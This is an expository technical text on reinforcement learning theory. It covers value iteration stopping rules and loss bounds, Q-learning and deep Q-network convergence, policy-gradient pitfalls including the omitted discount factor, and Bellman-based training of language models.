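After the first sweep, L has the higher score because the table had no information about $x$ when the sweep began. The first sweep adds the reward of 2 to the table at $x$, and the second carries it back to $s_0$, so an agent that acts on the latest scores then switches to R. (A policy-gradient method can fail to make this switch.) The third sweep changes nothing, so 1.8 and 2 are the exact solution.

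The values converge even from a poor initial guess. If both states start at 100, the first sweep gives 90 and 2, and the second gives 1.8 and 2. Both runs converge faster than the contraction property guarantees because no episode lasts longer than two steps.

In a process that never ends, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Belomestny and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the initial guesses between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

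A sweep requires on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. Policy iteration, the main alternative, computes the exact values of the current policy, makes the policy greedy with respect to them, and repeats. According to Cesa-Bianchi, solving the linear equations for these values adds $|S|^3$ operations per round. With 1,000 states and ten actions, this increases the total from about ten million operations to about a billion. However, policy iteration often needs fewer rounds. It stops at an optimal policy after finitely many rounds because each one improves the policy and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

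### When to stop, and what inexact values cost

A programmer who stops value iteration early doesn't know $V^{*}$ and so can't measure the error directly. The Bellman error, the difference between $TV$ and $V$, is available, because the next sweep computes it anyway. Let $\delta = \|TV-V\|_\infty$ be its largest size in any state. The distance from $V$ to $V^{*}$ is at most the distance from $V$ to $TV$ plus the distance from $TV$ to $V^{*}$. The first of these is $\delta$, and the second is at most $\gamma\|V-V^{*}\|_\infty$, by the contraction and the fact that $TV^{*} = V^{*}$. Rearranging gives the stopping rule

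$$\|V-V^{*}\|_\infty \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

To guarantee a value error of at most 0.1, the programmer can stop when the Bellman error falls to 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$, or to 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This rule can overestimate the value error. After the first sweep in the example, the Bellman error is 0.8, which gives a bound of 8, but the actual value error is 0.8.

The designer ultimately cares about the policy, so the next question is how much an agent loses by acting greedily on values that are slightly wrong. Suppose that $V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^{*}$ in every state. Each action's score is then wrong by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the action that looks best can be at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ worse than the one that is best. The shortfall of a policy equals its expected discounted sum of such losses, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the greedy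 policy $\pi$, therefore,

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, gave a different proof of this, starting from the state with the largest shortfall. Their bound is tighter by a factor of $\gamma$ than an earlier bound in a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. If the agent stores action values with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

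For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the greedy-policy bound is 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19.8 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) suggest that the bound is probably loose, and for most problems it is, but a two-state example attains it. In state A, the agent can stay, with a reward of −0.18 per step, or move to state B with zero reward and remain there forever with no further reward. Both states have a true value of 0. If the estimates are 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ staying has an estimated return of $-0.18 + 0.09 = -0.09$, and moving has the same estimated return, $0 - 0.09 = -0.09$. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will do so at every step, for a discounted return of $-0.18/(1-0.9) = -1.8$. Tightening the bound therefore requires further assumptions about the problem.

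The loss reaches the bound only if errors mislead the agent by the maximum amount at every step. In the $s_0$/$x$ example, an error of 0.1 loses no return because it doesn't change the greedy agent's choice. The agent would go back to L only if the estimate for $x$ fell from 2 to about 1.11, since $0.9 \times 1.11 \approx 1$. More generally, a greedy agent never chooses an action whose true score is more than $2\gamma\varepsilon$ below the best, so if every suboptimal action is further below the best than that, the greedy policy is exactly optimal.

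The bound grows from 1.8 to 19.8 but changes little as a share of the highest possible return. With rewards between 0 and 1, that return is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is 18% of it in the first case and 19.8% in the second. Singh and Yee interpret the result to mean that a greedy policy does no worse than one that loses about twice the approximation error at each step. However, an error of 0.1 is harder to achieve with the longer horizon. If the value error instead stays at 1% of the highest return, it grows from 0.1 to 1 and the bound grows from 1.8 to 198. No policy can lose more than 100, so a bound of 198 gives no assurance.

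A policy can lose little return and still fail at the task. Singh and Yee describe an agent whose only aim is to reach a goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away, its discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.005. A policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much return, which is well within the bound.

Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown in practice, *Upper bounds on policy loss* replaces it with $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ from the stopping rule, which gives a loss of at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bellman error of 0.1 then allows a loss of 18, more than the agent could earn. A direct argument removes one factor of $1-\gamma$ from the denominator. The table $TV$ lies within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^{*}$. Applying the greedy policy's own Bellman equation to $V$ also gives $TV$, so $TV$ lies within the same distance of $V^{\pi}$. The loss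 is therefore at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.8 for a Bellman error of 0.1. Singh and Yee refer readers to Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird for tighter bounds that need only the Bellman error. Williams and Baird returned to the subject in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994).

### Q-learning

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. The agent can still observe where its actions lead. Q-learning replaces the average over next states with one observed next state, and it corrects for the resulting noise by moving only part of the way. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent updates a single entry of its table:

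$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the step size.

The algorithm works with action values because the equation for $Q^{*}$ has the maximum inside the average over next states. One observed transition therefore gives a target that is correct on average for the current table, and repeated updates average out the noise. In the equation for $V^{*}$, the maximum is outside the average, so the agent would need to know the average for every action before it could compare them.

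In the $s_0$/$x$ example, suppose the table starts at zero, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the agent takes R and then "good" in every episode. After the first episode, its estimate for "good" is 1 but its estimate for R is still 0, because the entries for $x$ were still zero when R was updated. Over the next three episodes the estimate for R becomes 0.45, 0.9 and about 1.24, passing L's true value of 1 in the fourth episode. As in value iteration, information travels backwards one transition at a time. The constant step size works here because the example is deterministic.

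With random rewards or transitions, the step sizes must shrink at the right rate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^{*}$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent stores a separate entry for each state and action, it tries each action infinitely often in each state, and for each pair

$$\sum_{i} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty ,$$

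where $\alpha_i$ is the step size at the $i$-th trial of that pair. The condition on the sum ensures that the updates can correct an initial error of any size. The condition on the squares makes the noise die out. Step sizes of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ satisfy both. A constant step size of 0.1 violates the condition on the squares, and in a random environment the estimates would go on fluctuating around $Q^{*}$.

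Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one observed transition, and the deck has the newest card on top and the initial estimates at the bottom. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, and accepts it with probability equal to its step size. If the player rejects the card, they discard it and keep searching. After accepting a card, the player collects its reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the older cards. The Q-learning table after $n$ observations contains exactly the optimal values of the game with $n$ cards. As the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real process, so its optimal values approach $Q^{*}$.

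Later proofs rely directly on the contraction. Belomestny and colleagues split each update into a move towards $TQ$, which brings the table closer to $Q^{*}$, and noise whose mean is zero given everything observed so far. The step-size conditions make the accumulated noise vanish, which leaves only the contraction. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) credits a 1994 paper by John Tsitsiklis with extending the result to a far more general order of updates. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), Zhang verified the convergence theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4 for data collected by an agent along a single trajectory.

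Convergence can be slow, especially with little discounting. If the agent can sample any state and action at will, Q-learning needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, according to the results that Belomestny and colleagues survey. The best possible dependence has a power of 3 in place of 4, and an agent can achieve it by estimating the transition probabilities and then planning, or by averaging its successive Q-tables. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $0.99$ thus multiplies the requirement by 10,000 for plain Q-learning and by 1,000 for the best methods.

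### Deep Q-learning

A table with an entry for every screen of a video game would be far too large. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced it with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a value for each action. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. Mnih and colleagues attribute this instability to several causes. Successive screens resemble each other, so the network trains on highly correlated data. A small change in the values can change the policy and therefore the data that follow. The targets depend on the network being trained, so they shift whenever its estimates do.

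Their deep Q-network addresses the first two problems with experience replay. The agent stores its transitions in a memory $D$ and trains on random samples from it, which breaks up the correlations and mixes data from many earlier versions of the policy. For the shifting targets, the algorithm computes them with a separate copy of the network, the target network, whose parameters $\theta^{-}$ stay fixed for a set number of updates before the algorithm copies the current parameters $\theta$ into them again. Training reduces the squared difference

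$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

While $\theta^{-}$ is fixed, the network is trained by ordinary regression to predict the result of applying $T$ once to the old values. Copying the trained parameters into $\theta^{-}$ begins the next round. Deep Q-learning is therefore close to value iteration, but it fits a network instead of computing each sweep exactly.

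Mnih and colleagues trained agents on 49 Atari games, using the same network architecture and settings for each. Their method outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It did poorly at games that require long plans, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Removing either the replay memory or the target network hurt performance.

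The convergence proof doesn't carry over to the network. $T$ still contracts, but the network can represent only some value functions, and fitting it to the new targets can move the estimate back away from the fixed point. The estimates may diverge, and the stopping rule's guarantee no longer holds when the Bellman error is measured only on sampled transitions.

### What makes the fixed point a practical target

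A programmer can check the Bellman condition one state at a time. Suppose the agent in the $s_0$/$x$ example chooses L at $s_0$ and would choose "good" at $x$, so its values are 1 at $s_0$ and 2 at $x$. R is worth 1.8 at $s_0$, so the check fails there and shows that R is better than L. The agent's return of 1 isn't enough to show this, because a return is high or low only in comparison with those of other policies. In a large MDP, the programmer can test any state using only its actions and their possible next states, and can direct further computation to the states with the largest error.

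The target also doesn't depend on the start-state distribution $\rho$, because $\rho$ doesn't appear in $T$. A designer can therefore compute the values before knowing where the process will begin.

Finally, the agent can learn from behaviour other than its own. The probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ do not depend on who chose the action, and the target uses the value of the best next action in the table, whichever action was taken next. An engineer can therefore train a controller on logs from an older one. Experience replay depends on the same property because most of the stored transitions come from earlier policies. Watkins and Dayan note that the transitions need not form a continuous sequence. They also observe that if the algorithm endlessly repeats a limited set of transitions, it converges to the best actions for that sample, which may differ from the best actions for the real process.

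The data must cover every state and action, and the coverage determines how fast learning can go. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the long-run frequency of the state-action pair that the data contain least often. *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning and TD-Learning Variants* (2021) shows that an average update with step size 1 is still a contraction, with factor

$$1 - \mu_{\min}(1-\gamma),$$

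and *V-SHARE* (2026) derives the same factor. With 1,000 pairs in equal proportion and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 0.9999. A thousand such updates reduce the error by about 10%, as much as one full sweep guarantees. If the rarest pair accounts for one observation in a million, the same guarantee takes a million updates.

At $\mu_{\min} = 0$ the factor is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the logs for the $s_0$/$x$ example come from an operator who always chose L. An agent that starts with a table of zeros learns the correct value of 1 for L but never updates its estimate for R. It keeps choosing L and earns 1 when it could have earned 1.8. Its Bellman error on the logged data is zero, so the mistake can't be detected from those data.

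## Maximising the return directly with policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters to raise the start-state return $J$, rather than solving for the Bellman fixed point. They therefore aim only at J-optimality and learn mainly about the states that the current policy visits. This saves effort on irrelevant states, but it can also prevent the agent from discovering that a state it rarely visits matters.

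### The policy gradient theorem

The slope of $J$ looks hard to compute, because a change in the policy alters both the agent's actions and the states it reaches later. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy gets around this. Write $V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ and differentiate with respect to the parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla V^{\pi}(s').$$

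This is a fixed-policy Bellman equation with the first sum in place of the reward. Its solution is therefore the expected discounted total of that sum over the states the agent visits. Averaging over start states gives the policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999:

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

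where $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted occupancy of state $s$ over all actions. The formula contains no derivative of the occupancy, because $Q^{\pi}$ already includes the effect of an action on later states.

An agent can estimate the gradient from its own experience. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the theorem also reads

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

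Most implementations replace $Q^{\pi}$ with the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. The expected gradient stays the same and the estimates become less noisy. (An objective that reweights later visits, such as the one Jarboui and Perchet propose, has a different gradient.)

The occupancy $d^{\pi}(s)$ scales the correction that each state receives, so a state with zero occupancy receives none. If the agent reaches a state in one episode out of a thousand, an error there has about a thousandth of the influence of the same error in the start state.

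These weights seem suited to maximising $J$, since the shortfall $J^{*} - J(\pi)$ is also a sum of losses weighted by the policy's own occupancy. But those losses are calculated assuming that the agent acts optimally after the action, while the gradient is calculated assuming that it keeps following its current policy. A good action can therefore look bad if the current policy would follow it with poor ones.

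### A policy that stops improving too early

This happens in the $s_0$/$x$ example when "good" pays 2. The agent always starts in $s_0$, where L pays 1 and ends the process and R leads to $x$. Let $p$ be the probability of R, $q$ the probability of "good" in $x$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then

$$J = 1 - p + 1.8\,pq, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1.8q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1.8p .$$

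The best policy has $p = q = 1$ and earns 1.8. If instead $p = 0$ and $q$ is below $1/1.8 \approx 0.556$, the slope of the return in $q$ is zero because the agent never reaches $x$. The slope in $p$ is negative because choosing R would earn less than 1 on average, and $p$ can't fall below zero. An algorithm that adjusts $p$ and $q$ by following these slopes therefore stops at every such point, with a return of 1. It would have to raise both probabilities to increase the return.

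Gradient ascent can also end up at these points from a policy that does visit $x$. With very small steps, the quantity $(q - 0.556)^2 - p^2$ stays constant until a probability reaches 0 or 1, so every start with $p + q < 0.556$ leads to $p = 0$. From $p = q = 0.2$, for example, the return rises steadily from 0.872 to 1, but $q$ reaches only 0.26 before the visits to $x$ stop. About 15% of runs would end this way if the initial $p$ and $q$ were drawn uniformly at random. A start at $p = q = 0.5$ reaches the optimum.

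An update applied at every state, as in value iteration, avoids the trap. In $x$, "good" is worth 2 more than "bad" whatever $p$ is, so the update raises $q$ without the agent having to visit $x$, and R then becomes the better action in $s_0$.

### Start distributions that cover the states

The shortfall can also be written with the optimal policy's visits in place of the current policy's:

$$J^{*} - J(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\pi^{*}}(s) \sum_a \pi^{*}(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

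For the agent with $p = q = 0$, R has an advantage of $-1$ in $s_0$ and "good" has an advantage of 2 in $x$. The optimal policy's occupancies of these states are 1 and 0.9, so the shortfall is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. The only positive term comes from $x$, which the current policy never visits.

A designer can fix this by starting some training episodes in $x$, even if the finished agent will always start in $s_0$. If training starts in $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$, the slope in $q$ becomes $1.8\,\mu(s_0)\,p + 2\mu(x)$, which is positive even at $p = 0$. Once $q$ passes 0.556, the slope in $p$ also becomes positive, and both probabilities rise to 1.

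Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, made this condition precise. Their distribution mismatch coefficient compares the states an optimal policy visits with the states in which training starts:

$$D = \max_s \frac{(1-\gamma)\, d^{\pi^{*}}(s)}{\mu(s)} .$$

They assume exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate probability for every state and action. Gradient ascent then finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of steps on the order of

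$$\frac{|S||A|\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.9 if training starts in $x$ 10% of the time, and 90 if it starts there 0.1% of the time. The guaranteed number of steps grows 10,000-fold, but the actual slowdown is smaller. At $p = 0$, $q$ takes 100 times as long to climb from 0 to 0.556. If training never starts in $x$, $D$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Most software uses a softmax instead of adjusting probabilities directly. Each action in each state has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. No probability reaches exactly zero, so the agent always has some chance of visiting $x$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if every state has positive start probability, softmax gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to the optimal value in every state, so the policy is Bellman-optimal in the limit. They conjecture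 that convergence may be exponentially slow in the number of states, and leave open what happens if some states have zero start probability.

The $s_0$/$x$ example shows that learning can be extremely slow even when every action has positive probability. With a softmax, the slope of the return with respect to an action's score is the state's occupancy times the action's probability times its advantage, so scores change most slowly for rare actions in rarely visited states. Suppose every episode starts in $s_0$, with $p = q = 0.1$. Under gradient ascent with small steps, $p$ falls to about 0.0016 before $q$ passes 0.556 and $p$ begins to recover. If $q$ starts at 0.01 instead, $p$ falls below $10^{-24}$, and although the agent still escapes in theory, no training run would last long enough for it to do so.

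The problem is worse in long tasks. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end, where one of four actions in each state leads towards it. If the policy chooses that action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for large $H$. With $H = 1{,}000$ and their discount factor of $1000/1001$, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-119}$, while the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 125. A small gradient is therefore no evidence that a policy is good. Algorithms that explore deliberately can still solve the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length.

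The natural policy gradient removes the state weights. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the agent's behaviour. For a softmax with separate scores for every state, the occupancies cancel:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\, A^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$ with $\eta = 0.1$, $q$ passes 0.556 on the third step, and $p$ is still about 0.012. Agarwal and colleagues prove that at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps suffice, whatever the number of states and whatever the mismatch coefficient.

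This works because the update acts on every state, so it needs the advantages even in states the agent rarely visits. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, use a closely related update and obtain the values from a simulator that can start in any state with any action. They also assume a bounded mismatch coefficient. A robot that learns only from its own runs has no such simulator. It rarely visits $x$, which makes its ordinary gradient there small and would also make its estimates there poor.

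### The missing discount factor

In the sampled form of the theorem, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards inside $Q^{\pi}$, and an outer factor $\gamma^t$ discounts the whole correction at step $t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the outer factor reduces the correction at step 500 to less than 1% of its full size, so most of a long episode contributes almost nothing to the update. Practitioners usually omit the outer factor. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical program, which collects steps under the current policy, stores them, and samples from them uniformly, giving late steps as much weight as early ones.

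In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omit the outer factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions it. Two of the others contain false statements about which gradient the method follows.

Omitting the outer factor matters in principle because the resulting update may not be the gradient of any function, as the $s_0$/$x$ example shows. The agent reaches $x$ at step 1, so the outer factor there is 0.9. Dropping it changes the slope in $q$ from $1.8p$ to $2p$ and leaves the slope in $p$ at $1.8q - 1$. If these were the slopes of a smooth function $f(p,q)$, its mixed second derivatives would be equal. But the derivative of $1.8q - 1$ with respect to $q$ is 1.8, and the derivative of $2p$ with respect to $p$ is 2. The update therefore isn't the gradient of the discounted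 return, the average reward or any other objective. Nota and Thomas prove the general result with a similar two-step example that works for every $\gamma < 1$.

The idea that these methods maximise average reward goes back to a 2014 paper by Philip Thomas. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) cites it for the claim that the two are equivalent "in certain cases". According to Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, the equivalence requires that the distribution of states not depend on the policy. Most tasks don't meet this condition, because the agent's actions determine which states it visits. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also traces the error to this dependence. Without the outer discount factor, the update captures how the parameters change the values of states but not how they change how often the agent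 visits them.

An update can be useful without being a gradient, but Nota and Thomas built a task in which this one leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, the probability $p$ of choosing action A over action B, which is the same in every state. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the second, A gives −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to a penalty of 100. If only the immediate reward counts, always choosing A gives a return of 1 and always choosing B gives −1. If all rewards count fully, the returns are 99 and −99.

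With $\gamma = 0$, updates at the first state move the parameter towards A with strength $2p(1-p)$. Updates at the second state move it towards B with strength $4p(1-p)$, because only the immediate rewards of −2 and 2 count there. The correct gradient would give the second state zero weight. Without the outer factor, the second state's updates are stronger, so the agent converges to always choosing B. Nota and Thomas chose $\gamma = 0$ for simplicity and argue that similar examples exist in long tasks with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or above. In a revision of October 2026, they stress that the theorem covers only the plain update with data from the current policy. It does not establish how a complete algorithm behaves when it reuses old data or adds other terms.

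The counterexample depends on the shared parameter. If every state has its own parameters, changing the state weights changes how fast each state improves but not which action is best there. Wang and colleagues prove that updates without the outer factor then still reach the maximum discounted return, given exact values and a start distribution that covers all states. They also work out when the omission helps. With a softmax, a unique best action in each state and the same step size, the remaining errors of the two updates eventually approach the ratio

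$$\frac{\text{error without } \gamma^t}{\text{error with } \gamma^t} \;\to\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_s \frac{d_{\gamma}(s)}{d(s)},$$

where $d_{\gamma}(s)$ and $d(s)$ are the discounted and undiscounted shares of time that the optimal policy spends in $s$. Suppose there are two states. If the discounted shares are 80% and 20% and the undiscounted shares 60% and 40%, the ratio is about 0.92, so dropping the factor is slightly faster. If the shares go from 60% and 40% to 80% and 20%, it is about 1.38. The omission helps when it gives the neglected state more weight.

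Neural networks share parameters between states, so restoring $\gamma^t$ could help or hurt. Zhang and colleagues tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated walking robots. They compared the usual version, which omits $\gamma^t$, with a corrected version that restores it, in 12 combinations of robot and discount factor, with 30 runs for each. The usual version did better in 8 of the 12, even though they scored both versions on discounted return, which the corrected version is meant to maximise.

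Their explanation is that late steps help the network learn useful features of the state. To test it, they built a third version that used the extra weight on late steps only to train a second policy, which shared the lower layers of the network but never controlled the robot. This version improved on the corrected one in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5. They then reversed the sign of the reward after the point where $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Late steps now rewarded the opposite behaviour, and ordinary PPO did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of the 12 tasks. Omitting the factor therefore assumes that good behaviour late in an episode resembles good behaviour early on.

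Including the factor matters less as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Wang and colleagues show that the difference between the two gradients, once both are normalised, falls at least in proportion to $1-\gamma$. In their experiments with neural networks on two grid worlds and a swinging two-link arm, training with and without the factor generally became more alike as $\gamma$ rose. At lower values of $\gamma$, the version without the factor often learned faster, though on one of the grids the version with it sometimes improved faster at first. A developer who wants a high discounted return at $\gamma = 0.9$ has reason to test both versions, but at 0.999 the choice will rarely matter unless episodes are very long.

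### Language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the prompt is the start state and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word) to the text. On problems with checkable answers, the reward often arrives only at the end, when a program grades the answer. Answers have finite length, so developers usually set $\gamma = 1$. $J$ is then the average score over the training prompts, whose distribution is $\rho$. The outer factor is also 1 at every step, so dropping it changes nothing.

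Many current methods also do without a learned value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for instance, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It raises the probability of every token in an answer that scores above the average and lowers the probability of every token in one that scores below it. This avoids training a second network, but it does not identify which tokens affected the score.

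The problem of unvisited states remains. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the developer samples 16 answers, about 98% of groups contain no correct answer. The answers in such a group all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A longer line of reasoning can also be like action R, because it earns a reward only if the model can finish it. If the model usually fails, training makes it attempt such reasoning less often, so it gets less practice. Shared parameters may help, because the model can learn the missing skill from easier prompts.

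Value-based methods offer an alternative. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) trains a model to make its values consistent along a complete answer. Without the regularising terms, the loss for an answer with $H$ tokens is

$$\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[\,Q(s_h,a_h) - r_h - V(s_{h+1})\,\big]\Big)^2 ,$$

where each bracket is the Bellman residual, the Bellman error observed at one token. An older approach squares each residual separately and therefore needs a reward for every token. In the trajectory version the rewards enter only through their sum, so the final grade is enough. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to arithmetic, with one sampled answer per prompt and no separate network for the values.

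When the next state is random, a loss on squared residuals also penalises that randomness, and removing the penalty takes two independent samples of the next state. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* credits the trajectory form with avoiding this problem. The more basic reason the problem doesn't arise is that adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the residual at each token contains no such randomness.

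The loss on an answer can be zero even when the Bellman equation fails at some tokens, because residuals such as 0.4 and −0.4 cancel in the sum. If other answers share the first token but continue differently, an error at that token can cancel in all of them only if each continuation contains an offsetting error. This is how a single grade per answer can still assign credit to individual tokens. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* argues that the equation doesn't need to hold at every token, because weaker control of the errors is enough to maximise the regularised return. The method thus uses a Bellman equation to pursue the same criterion as GRPO, the return over prompts. It also depends on the answers in the data, since a solution that no one has sampled adds nothing to the loss. But the loss is defined for any recorded answer with a grade, so a developer could in principle add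 solutions from a stronger model or a person, much as starting some episodes in $x$ lets the agent learn the value of "good".

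## Choosing a criterion when values or policies are approximated

When policies are represented exactly, a Bellman-optimal policy is available and the exact sizes of the start weights don't matter. When a policy has fewer parameters than states, there may be no available policy that is best in every state, so the choice of policy can depend on those weights.

Suppose an agent's sensor gives the same reading in states $x$ and $y$, so the agent must take the same action in both. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, action 2 gives a reward of 0 in $x$ and 2 in $y$, and both actions end the process.

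| Policy | Value in $x$ | Value in $y$ | $J$, if the process starts in $x$ with probability $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 2 | $2(1-w)$ |

The optimal values are 1 and 2, but they belong to a policy that the agent can't represent. Of the two deterministic policies it can represent, each is better in one state and worse in the other. Randomizing doesn't help, because if the agent takes action 1 with probability $p$, its values are $p$ and $2(1-p)$, and raising one lowers the other. No policy the agent can represent is therefore best in every state, but $J$ still has a maximum. Action 1 is better if $w$ is above 2/3 and action 2 is better if it is below, so the designer has to know which side of 2/3 the true value of $w$ lies on.

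An algorithm with no explicit weights still weights states implicitly. For example, if Q-learning keeps one estimate per action for this sensor reading, each estimate approaches that action's average reward in the training data. If 80% of the data for each action come from $x$, the estimates approach 0.8 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2, so the greedy agent takes action 1. If the agent then starts in $x$ and $y$ equally often, it earns 0.5 on average, whereas action 2 would have earned 1.

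### Discounting in tasks that never end

Naik and colleagues base their case against discounting on this problem. They consider continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, where the agent never returns to a fixed start. The obvious way to give each policy a single number is to take a weighted average of its state values, $\sum_s \mu(s)V^{\pi}(s)$, which requires choosing the weights $\mu$.

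Using the start-state distribution gives $J$, which Naik and colleagues say puts too much emphasis on the beginning of a long life. Suppose the process in the example continues forever, and the next state is $x$ with probability 0.7 and $y$ with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does. Action 1 now earns an average of 0.7 per step in the long run, and action 2 earns 0.6. But if the process starts in $y$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, action 2 has a discounted return of 7.4 and action 1 only 6.3. The agent would choose action 2 because it earns more on the first step, even though it earns less on average on every later step. From $x$, action 1 has the higher return, 7.3 compared with 5.4, so neither policy is better from both states. Action 1 becomes better from both only when $\gamma$ exceeds $20/21$ (about 0.952).

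Naik and colleagues consider two ways to make the objective fit a long-lived agent. One is to let $\gamma$ approach 1. The other is to weight each state by $w_\pi(s)$, the fraction of steps that the policy spends there in the long run. Both give the average reward per step.

For the second, the derivation takes a few lines. Long-run frequencies stay the same from one step to the next, so

$$\sum_s w_\pi(s)\,p_\pi(s' \mid s) = w_\pi(s'),$$

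where $p_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Multiply the fixed-policy Bellman equation by $w_\pi(s)$ and add over all states. With $r_\pi(s)$ for the policy's expected reward in $s$, this gives

$$\sum_s w_\pi(s)V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s')V^{\pi}(s').$$

The first sum on the right is the average reward $\bar r(\pi)$, and the last sum is the same as the one on the left. Therefore

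$$\sum_s w_\pi(s)V^{\pi}(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

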